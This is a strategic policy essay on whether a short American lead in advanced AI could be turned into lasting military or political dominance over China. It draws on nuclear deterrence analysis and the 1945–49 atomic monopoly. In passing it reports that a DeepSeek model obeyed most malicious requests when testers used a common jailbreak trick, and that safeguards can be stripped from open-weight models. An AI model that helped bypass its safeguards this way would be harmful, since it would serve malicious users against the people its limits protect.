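Software for autonomous weapons can spread in weeks, but the weapons themselves take longer to build. An army with 100,000 drones can quickly load a better swarm-control program onto them, while an army with 1,000 would need to build many more drones to benefit as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast anyone can build them.

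China may well be able to field drones faster than the United States. It accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin, and Amodei's worry about its industrial base applies here. The United States could have the better program for a year and still end the year with fewer drones in the field than China.

Faster weapons research is the most ambitious route and the one Aschenbrenner's comparison depends on. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States would have been sorely tempted to strike first if it had had a working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. In fact, progress was slow enough for the Soviets to diversify their nuclear forces in time. If AI automated military research, the leader might jump years or decades ahead before its rival could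 respond.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the most detailed account of how better designs could become weapons that are cheaper or faster to build. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, even without better robots, because so much of the price of aerospace equipment goes to paying engineers, lawyers and compliance staff. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration for another 21 to 22 per cent.

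Those shares are too small to account for a tenfold drop in cost. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies' costs would fall by a half to two thirds, and their products would be two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, mostly of building and launching things, to between a third and a fifth of what they are now. Pimpale thinks much of that is possible because the price of parts also includes research costs. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. The cost of specialised electronics probably could fall that far, but there is less room to cut the cost of propellant, metal and test stands.

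A cheaper programme also doesn't necessarily arrive sooner. One that delivers in the mid-2030s takes many years to field, and the leader would have to stay ahead for most of them. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. AI might shorten those stages too, but wind tunnel tests, flight tests and crew training all take time that better thinking can't eliminate.

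### What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

A *second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider nuclear deterrence central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war, since either side could expect to be destroyed if it attacked. Deterrence also limits what a stronger state can demand. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage over Moscow on the issues that matter most to Russia.

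A decisive strategic advantage over China would therefore require a way to escape Chinese retaliation. Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House, lists three: destroying all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cutting the command networks that would order a launch, or shooting down whatever the rival fires back. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make this possible through better sensors, cheap interceptors and millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage launch sites. In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability.

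Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is full of noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An attacker might hope to find them by using AI to combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor. Pimpale suggests using radar satellites, which in some conditions can detect the wake of a moving submarine, and laser satellites, which can detect objects down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine continuously.

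An attacker needs to know where every submarine is at the same moment, so detection that works only in good conditions is not enough. Clouds over one patrol area could hide a submarine carrying as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy adds that the attacker would need an enormous number of drones, that most drones have little endurance, and that some would operate in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

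Submarines have been vulnerable to tracking before and can be again. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, whose research Winter-Levy describes, think the Soviets were slow to adapt. But even then the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet force in one attack.

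Mobile launchers look more exposed. China and Russia carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places, and AI is already good at searching for objects like these. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of images to train on. AI would help an attacker even if it only narrowed down a launcher's location. In most public modelling, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller area requires fewer warheads.

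The defender's countermeasures are mostly cheap. Thomas MacDonald, a specialist whom Lalwani cites, describes netting over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. A country two years behind in AI can still do all of this. The window formula assumes that the rival needs the same capability as the leader, but here the rival needs only a countermeasure. It can start work as soon as it sees the new satellites going up, so a leader that needs years to build its sensors may have no window.

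Missile defence has to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals can disguise their missile tests to mislead the algorithms trained on them. A rival that could no longer get missiles through might use other means, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing, which has a reported range of thousands of miles.

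Pimpale's case for missile defence depends on the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. In his example, the defence loses the spending contest if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but wins if the interceptor costs $100,000. That would take a hundredfold fall in cost, and he forecasts that AI will bring only a tenfold one. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the other side could still add decoys that cost far less than either.

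Attacks on command systems are the hardest to assess, because they depend on secret software and AI is quickly getting better at finding software flaws. Winter-Levy considers such attacks the most plausible route. A successful intrusion would probably delay retaliation, and the attacker would have to use that time to destroy the weapons. The attacker could not test its malware on the real network, since an intrusion there might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

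Cutting off the leadership may not prevent a nuclear launch. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if the leaders appeared to be dead. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states that doubt their ability to retaliate to be more willing to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation. The threat to command systems may therefore make such arrangements more common.

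### Why partial success may not be usable

Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 mobile launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a chance of about 99.9 per cent against each launcher. In practice, failures would probably be correlated, because a decoy that fools the system once may fool it everywhere. The attacker would also have to hit the rival's submarines and silos within the same few minutes, before the rival could launch on warning.

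Strategists disagree about how useful it is to be able to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy says most academics think anything short of near-certainty is worthless, because even if a strike destroyed 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the rest would still devastate the United States. The American government has long preferred *damage limitation*. On this view, losing two cities is vastly better than losing 20, and a rival will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States could limit its losses.

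Damage limitation is the best use that advocates of a lead have for an imperfect capability. Washington might gain bargaining power from the capability without attacking, but only if the rival believes it is real and Washington seems willing to risk the cities it would still lose. A president would have to trust an AI system's finding that it had located every Chinese weapon, even though nobody can rehearse the attack. Winter-Levy thinks leaders would be cautious because they can picture a nuclear war much more clearly than losing an AI race.

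The likely number of civilian deaths might also deter a president. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles would let an attacker use very small warheads and keep the death toll in the tens of thousands instead of the millions. That could be true of silos, whose locations the attacker knows. But small warheads would be useful against a launcher that could be anywhere in a wide area only if the attacker had already located it almost exactly.

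### How large a lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that the first country to cross some threshold would dominate every country just behind it. If AI progress is pictured as a series of capability levels, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. If so, dominance depends on the distance between the two sides, and being first to AGI may not be enough. They don't convert levels into months, so their argument sets no minimum length for the lead. But it does show that a small lead in superintelligence would not necessarily be decisive, however powerful superintelligence is.

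They also doubt that anyone can get far enough ahead. Each improvement may cost more than the last, which favours followers. They put AI companies at levels two to three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a leading state. A company could not reach that level in a few months. A rival that saw itself falling behind could also sabotage or attack data centres.

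These doubts change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to describe the race. Racing while the rival holds back falls in value from 4 to 3, the same as when both hold back, and both racing falls from 2 to 1 because of the added dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing still does at least as well as holding back whatever the rival does, since both earn 3 if the rival holds back, and racing earns 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. But mutual restraint is now stable, because neither side gains by breaking it. This result depends on the two values of 3 being exactly equal. If an advocate of racing thinks a decisive advantage is worth having and even slightly more likely than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does.

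Advocates can reply that the gap between the leader and its rival may grow very quickly. Aschenbrenner expects that if AI takes over AI research, systems will go from roughly human ability to much greater ability within a few months. The leader could then be at level 30 while a rival six months behind was still at 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this for the sake of argument, but answer that such rapid progress would make it harder for any government to control its own AI, and that if governments lost control, none of them would hold the advantage.

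Winter-Levy argues that the dispute depends on whether AI progress turns into a usable threat to the rival's arsenal faster than the rival adapts. A sudden advance in analysing existing intelligence could do so because it would be hard to see, while tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be too visible. He expects testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to delay the leader even after an overnight breakthrough, though he says nobody can know for how long. Lalwani grants that very fast progress could change the whole assessment, and she wants governments to prepare for it even if they think it unlikely.

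A state could still gain a great deal without being able to disarm its rival. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower world domination from the claim that the United States can achieve this soon enough and under present conditions. If only the first is true, Washington might be able to win a war with China with terrible losses, or to bargain harder, but not to dictate terms. He adds that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, though it was far stronger. Those wars were attempts to remake another country's politics, which is harder than destroying its forces. The United States beat Iraq's army in 100 hours in 1991, but spent years after 2003 trying to build a stable government there. Amodei's hope of spreading democracy is closer to the harder task.

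## Making a temporary advantage last

If an American lab reaches AGI a year before any Chinese lab, the United States has a year to turn its lead into a lasting advantage. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern complains that people who want to race rarely say how it would do that. He imagines that the United States wins, and that the shock prompts China to start a crash programme that catches up in a year. Until then, only the United States has AGIs, and it has millions of them. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, share the technology to placate China, or enjoy a year of very fast growth. Gwern suspects that governments would avoid all the drastic options in favour of an easier stopgap. He also rejects the answer that the AGIs will find a solution, because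 they may only propose plans that their owners have already refused to carry out.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks similar questions about how a national AI project would end: which capability would settle the contest, and how little interference in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable afterwards. MIRI opposes such a project, but suggests that aiming at one specific strategic capability may be much safer than building superintelligence and hoping that it produces something decisive. MIRI also warns that a government might win and still not act, because the necessary measures were too invasive or people feared abuses of power at home.

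Advocates suggest different uses for a temporary lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the leader to enforce safety norms and a nonproliferation regime. Amodei wants the leader to recruit allies until its adversaries are isolated. Anthropic rejects the idea that the race has a finish line, so in its account the leader uses the year to get further ahead. This approach answers Gwern only if the leader can keep renewing its lead.

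### Whether the lead compounds

Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow. Even shortages of chips and energy might not stop this, since AI could design faster chips. But the gap in capability could grow without the leader getting more months ahead.

Suppose that American and Chinese systems both double in capability every six months and that China is six months behind. American systems are then twice as capable as Chinese ones. A year later, both have improved fourfold. The absolute gap is four times as large, but American systems are still twice as capable, and China still reaches each American level six months late.

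Faster progress doesn't change this by itself. Suppose each advance speeds up research, so that the leader's next four doublings take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. The follower starts six months later and goes through the same stages at the same speed. When the leader finishes its fourth doubling, the follower hasn't finished its first, and the leader's systems are more than eight times as capable. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could be decisive is most plausible in this situation. Yet the follower still finishes its fourth doubling six months after the leader. If progress then stalls, because automated research yields less than people hoped or needs more compute than anyone has, the follower reaches the same limit and catches up.

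The American lead, measured in months, grows only if American labs get through each stage faster than Chinese labs later do. If American labs are 10 per cent faster, Chinese labs need 1.1 months to match one month of American progress, so the lead grows by a tenth of a month with each month of American progress.

| How much faster the leader is | Time for a 6-month lead to reach 12 months | Time for it to reach 24 months |
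|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5 years | 15 years |
| 25 per cent | 2 years | 6 years |
| 50 per cent | 1 year | 3 years |
| 100 per cent | 6 months | 18 months |

American labs would have to be about a fifth faster than Chinese ones at every stage to extend a seven-month lead to Anthropic's figure of 12 months within two years, and about 70 per cent faster to extend it to 24 months. A large surplus of chips could produce a difference like that, because automated researchers need chips to run on. But the follower knows which results are possible and can copy methods. In the worst case that Situational Awareness considers, China steals a finished automated researcher, starts its own rapid improvement, and gets to superintelligence first by taking less care.

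Evidence through the end of 2026 doesn't show the American lead compounding. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Most estimates of the lead in 2026 fall between three and nine months. If AI assistance had made American labs 25% faster than Chinese ones throughout that period, the lead should have grown by four or five months. The comparison is rough, since Amodei was judging one model and the later estimates use various tests. Chinese labs' use of distillation and rented chips may also have hidden a real effect of AI assistance.

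In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic predicts compounding but gives no measurement of how much AI already speeds up research. AI could be making American labs much faster without lengthening their lead, if Chinese labs gain as much from using American models. The tighter rules on rented chips and the new defences against distillation should make 2027 a better test. If they work, they would lengthen the lead once. If the lead then kept growing with no further tightening, that would be good evidence of compounding.

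### Growth, factories and defences

A leader could also use the time to grow richer. Aschenbrenner thinks AI and robots could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade at most the leading economies would dwarf the others. If the leader grows by 30 per cent a year and the follower by 5, the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's rises by only 24 per cent in one year and 53 per cent in two, but more than eightfold in ten.

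If the follower then gets the same AI and grows at the same rate, the leader keeps that gain but doesn't increase it. An economy 50 per cent larger could pay for many more ships and interceptors, so a two-year lead would leave a lasting military advantage. But this depends on building factories and power stations almost as soon as the AI arrives. Gwern imagines one year of growth at a little over 10 per cent, in which the leader would gain only about 5 per cent on a rival growing at 5 per cent.

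China could also undo the gain by building faster once it had comparable AI. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while permits and environmental review can delay American projects by a decade. A year's lead in AI helps a country less if it needs several extra years to connect its robot factories to the grid.

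Repairing software may be a more dependable way to make a temporary lead last. If American companies use a better model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, those flaws stay fixed after China gets an equally good model. Anthropic expects this work to make it harder for Chinese hackers to gain and keep access to American networks. The work never ends, because new code brings new flaws, but it can start within weeks and doesn't require Beijing's agreement. It is probably the best modest answer to Gwern. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* finds defence unconvincing as a complete strategy, because some weapons, particularly biological ones, look much easier to build than to stop.

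### Binding other countries

Amodei's carrot works by making other countries dependent on American AI. A country that runs its hospitals, banks and ministries on American models and chips would find it expensive to switch, even after China had something as good. Anthropic describes a cycle in which the lead attracts allies, the allies enlarge the market for American AI and adopt the coalition's rules, and talented researchers keep moving to where the best work is. The extra revenue would pay for more chips, so the lead could also speed up the leader's progress.

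This takes years, because other countries have to build data centres and reorganise their work around the models. China can compete for these countries without having the best model. Anthropic worries about Huawei and Alibaba selling cheap data centres that run on older chips and host models that are slightly worse but good enough. Many governments would accept that trade, especially if they feared that Washington might cut them off. American satellite makers lost foreign customers in this way after 1998.

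The offer has a further weakness with China itself. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wants adversaries to give up competing with the democracies "in order to receive all the benefits" of powerful AI. Three months later, he wrote in a footnote that the goal was not to deny China those benefits in science, medicine and quality of life, only to prevent its military dominance. That position is humane, but if Beijing can expect the new medicines anyway, it has less reason to abandon its own programme. The coalition could still withhold chips and its strongest models, though only until China had its own.

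Technical standards can outlast the lead that produced them, because equipment already in use depends on them. But Anthropic doesn't spell out the rules it wants democracies to set during their lead, or explain why China would keep to them after catching up. Judging by Anthropic's own figures, American practice doesn't seem to spread easily. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

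A follower can also defeat a safety rule without breaking it at home. If a Chinese lab releases a strong open-weight model, anyone in the world can remove its safeguards. Rules about how AI systems connect to one another might last simply because following them is convenient, but bans on building certain systems need enforcement.

### Imposing a regime

Aschenbrenner has enforcement in mind, modelled on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with civilian technology and backed the rules with its military power. But the regime's central treaty dates from 1968, almost two decades after the American nuclear monopoly ended, and Moscow helped to write it. The regime is therefore weak evidence that a leader can impose such rules on its main rival.

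An AI regime would need a way to detect secret projects. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), an opinion piece urging a deal with China to bar superintelligence, notes that large data centres can be detected by their power use. It proposes adding location trackers to AI chips and threatening cyberattacks on the offending data centres if China cheated. It also argues that the threat may be unnecessary, because many leading Chinese academics already fear the technology and a report from a Central Committee meeting lists AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters.

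Detection works well while training a powerful system takes an enormous building full of chips, but training may not always need so many. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. If that continued, a system that first took a million chips would take about 60,000 two years later and about 1,000 after five years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, and a regime designed during a two-year lead would soon need powers that nobody had negotiated. Controls on chip manufacturing might stay effective for longer than searches for data centres.

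The leader could instead try to stop the rival's programme by threats or force. Sabotage would be quickest, but its effects wear off. An operation that set China back six months would add six months to the lead, after which Washington would have to repeat it against data centres that Beijing had moved or hardened. China could attack American data centres in return. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a world in which states hold back each other's AI by sabotage stays stable only while they can see and reach one another's projects, which is easier when training needs many thousands of chips in one place.

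China's nuclear weapons weaken threats of open force. Even an early artificial superintelligence (ASI) would struggle to disable them, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. As long as China can retaliate, Washington can't simply order it to give up AI.

### Whether others would join or resist

Amodei himself says it is unclear whether a unipolar world, in which only the United States and its allies had powerful AI, would last. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a single dominant power makes the world more stable. Power transition theorists think the danger is greatest when a rising state draws level with the dominant one. Kenneth Waltz thought a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several, partly because each watches the other closely and responds early. If followers can catch up in AI within a year or two, a unipolar world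 would enter this dangerous period almost as soon as it began, and the leader would be tempted to attack while it was still ahead.

Dominance also gives the leader less control than its advocates tend to assume. In the 1990s the United States had no rival of comparable strength, yet it couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. A leader that finds this level of dominance insufficient may seek more, which would give other states more reason to unite against it.

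Advocates reply that a state facing a much stronger coalition may prefer to join it. That choice depends on how long the state expects the lead to last. Suppose, with invented figures, that powerful AI is worth 10 a year to a country that lacks it, and that joining the American side means losing independence worth 2 a year for as long as the arrangement holds. A country that joins gains a net 8 a year from the start, while one that refuses gains nothing during the lead and 10 a year once it has its own AI. If the lead lasts two years, the total gain from refusing catches up with the total gain from joining after ten years. If the lead lasts ten years, catching up takes fifty.

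The figures leave out the threat of force, which makes refusing less attractive, and the risk that Washington will demand more later, which makes joining less attractive. They still show why few countries would join if everyone expects the lead to be short, and why the advocates' reply works better for some countries than for others. Most countries will never build a frontier model and are choosing between suppliers, so an American lead of even a year could persuade many of them to join, whereas China expects to have its own model.

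Beijing might still join if it had to make few enough concessions. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends that Washington reassure Chinese leaders that it doesn't mean to destabilise their rule, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while competing for nuclear dominance. But Amodei also hopes his entente will spread democracy, which would make such reassurance hard to believe.

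## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a test case

A democracy has held a temporary lead in a supposedly decisive weapon once before. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan within a month. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American lead lasted 49 months, about twice the longest lead Anthropic hopes for in AI, and the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons during that time.

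The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the Cold War went on for another forty. Some people in the AI industry have expected a similarly short lead in AI to be enough. In Mallaby and McGuire's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Sebastian Mallaby recalls the head of a major lab telling him that America only had to slow China down for three or four years, because the race would then be over.

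### A small arsenal

The United States had very few bombs for most of the monopoly. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the higher estimates come from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by NRDC, an American environmental group.

| Year | Official count | NRDC estimate |
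|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

By the official count, 123 of the 170 bombs in the 1949 stockpile were new that year, so the arsenal became large just as the monopoly ended. Few people in Washington had known how small it was before then. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a January 1946 war plan that assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true number in 1947.

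Getting the bombs to their targets was another problem. The first American plan for a war with the Soviet Union relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*), and planners had little idea where many of the targets were. In 1949 a military committee studied what an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. It expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but thought it might strengthen the population's will to fight. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee did not think the attack would defeat the Soviet Union.

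The Americans thus spent most of their lead fielding usable weapons. The Soviets were also slow to field theirs. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. American superiority in usable weapons therefore lasted well beyond the monopoly, as the window formula predicts when both sides take years to field a weapon.

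### A wrong forecast

In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and that mid-1950 was "remotely possible". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 14 months later, in August 1949. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

Much of the error came from contempt for Soviet industry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared the two countries to an automobile and an oxcart. He also thought the Soviets had too little high-grade uranium. CIA agents had learned that factories in Soviet-occupied Germany were making a form of calcium used to produce uranium metal, but the analysts who wrote the forecasts did not take this into account.

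Espionage explains only part of the mistake. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it they would probably have had a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still well before the forecast date. The Americans also gave information away in August 1945 by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how they had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves had supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets.

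Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had made a better forecast in September 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But many officials were so sure of the lead that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests. The Air Force built one anyway, and Washington learned that its monopoly was over when filters on a weather plane picked up radioactive debris.

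### What the monopoly achieved

The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe throughout the American monopoly, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, at first took a hard line, expecting the bomb to give him leverage. By late 1945, Zaidi and Dafoe write, he had found that it wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets, and he turned to proposals for international control.

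Berlin is a better case for the monopoly's defenders. In June 1948 the Soviets cut off land routes to the western half of the city. The United States supplied it by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, although these were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not shoot down the supply planes, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. American officials concluded that their mixture of restraint and resolve had worked. The bomb may have deterred Stalin from going further, but the airlift was defeating the blockade on its own, and nobody can separate the two effects.

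Stalin's behavior after the monopoly ended also suggests that it had restrained him somewhat. Burr reports that having the bomb emboldened him to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The bomb was not the only reason, since the communist victory in China in 1949 had also strengthened his position.

The most durable American gain was NATO, which the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in April 1949. Western Europe's armies were far smaller than the Soviet Union's, and the bomb made an American promise to defend the region more believable. NATO is the best historical support for Amodei's idea that a leader can use its time to build a coalition. But the members joined mainly because they feared the Soviet Union, and they did not get a share of the technology in return. Truman ignored a secret wartime agreement to cooperate with Britain on atomic research,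 and Britain built its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952.

The American bomb also sped up the Soviet programme, which had been small during the war. Stalin committed fully to it after Hiroshima, and one historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite thinks it cost more in absolute terms than the American programme. It is hard to say when the Soviets would have built a bomb if the Americans had never used theirs, but its use proved that such a weapon would work.

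### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the American government offered to give up its monopoly. The offer began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote most of it. They thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting uranium to weapons, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own all the uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the final stages.

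Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, partly because Congress trusted him. In his opening speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch called the decision a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). But he had made the terms harder for Moscow to accept. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities, while the Americans kept their bombs.

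Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued that the Soviets' only bargaining power came from American ignorance of how far their research had progressed and how much uranium they had. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before Washington decided whether to proceed. Inspection would also have identified targets for American bombers.

Moscow replied within days with a plan that was equally one-sided in its own favor. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, which in practice meant the United States would disarm first. Each country's own courts would punish violations. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

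Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. They think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The American lead seems to have made compromise less attractive to both sides. American officials who expected to keep the monopoly for years saw little need to make concessions, and Stalin preferred to catch up rather than give up his programme while he was behind.

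Amodei's entente resembles an earlier American idea. In 1944 and 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the United States could trade atomic information for a more liberal Soviet government. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a complete misunderstanding of what Soviet leaders wanted. A regime will concede a great deal for a weapon that protects it, but it will not give up its hold on power to get one.

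### Proposals to strike first

Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force to stop the Soviets getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviets accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on their nuclear plants. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. A listener at one of his speeches remembered him going beyond threats and saying that America should attack before the Soviets had the bomb, though this account relies on the listener's memory.

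In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike an enemy preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked those paragraphs for President Truman's attention and told him the decision was political. Truman never adopted the policy, and in his memoirs he wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". In 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College after he publicly recommended preventive war.

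Moral objections were only part of the reason the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme during its monopoly. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. The Air Force had few bombs and knew little about Soviet sites, so it could not be sure of destroying the programme, and the Soviet army could have responded by occupying much of western Europe. Many officials also thought they could contain Soviet expansion through economic aid and alliances.

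Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence also helped keep the peace, because officials who believed the monopoly would last for years saw no urgent need to strike. If the CIA had predicted in July 1948 that the Soviets would test a bomb within 14 months, the hawks could have cited that as a deadline for attacking. The belief that led Washington to waste its lead may therefore also have kept it from starting a war.

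### The "wasting asset"

Talk of preventive war grew after the monopoly ended. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) traces how the expected loss of nuclear superiority shaped American strategy from 1949 to 1954. In his account, officials thought constantly about which side time favoured. In late 1950, with American troops retreating in Korea and rearmament barely under way, they feared a general war and tried hard to avoid provoking one. By 1953 the United States was much stronger, and officials were more willing to escalate but knew the advantage would not last. President Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war that year, and his administration formally rejected it at the end of 1954.

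The figures fit this account. The United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953. In April 1950 a government report, NSC 68, called for a huge military build-up in response to the Soviet bomb. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* says the report was likely to be forgotten until events abroad intervened. Truman's government adopted it after North Korea invaded the South that June. *NSC 68 and the Soviet threat* (2009) puts American defence spending at 6.9 per cent of national output in fiscal 1951 and 13.8 per cent in fiscal 1953.

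The United States was militarily strongest, and most willing to run risks, several years after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. This complicates planning around an AI lead, because a government might likewise gain the benefits only when it can already see them fading. Even at its strongest, though, the United States did not force a settlement on Moscow.

### Whether nuclear superiority helps in coercion

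Historians and political scientists still disagree about how nuclear weapons affect bargaining, and *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither theory nor history has fully explained American choices about them. The statistical evidence is also divided. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 meant to make an opponent give something up. They found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and that using them to win a limited dispute would harm the attacker too much for the threat to be believable.

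Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He compared 52 pairings of nuclear states in crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. One crisis can include several pairings, so the evidence is weaker than 52 independent cases would be.

The two findings can both be true because they answer different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having nuclear weapons helps a state make demands, as the United States could in 1945. Kroenig asks whether having more of them helps when both sides are armed, which is closer to the American position towards China today. His result gives advocates of an AI lead some support if AI would let Washington limit the damage from Chinese retaliation. But it does not establish that an advantage in software would have the same effect as a larger arsenal, and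 dictating a permanent settlement is much harder than prevailing in a crisis.

### How far the analogy holds

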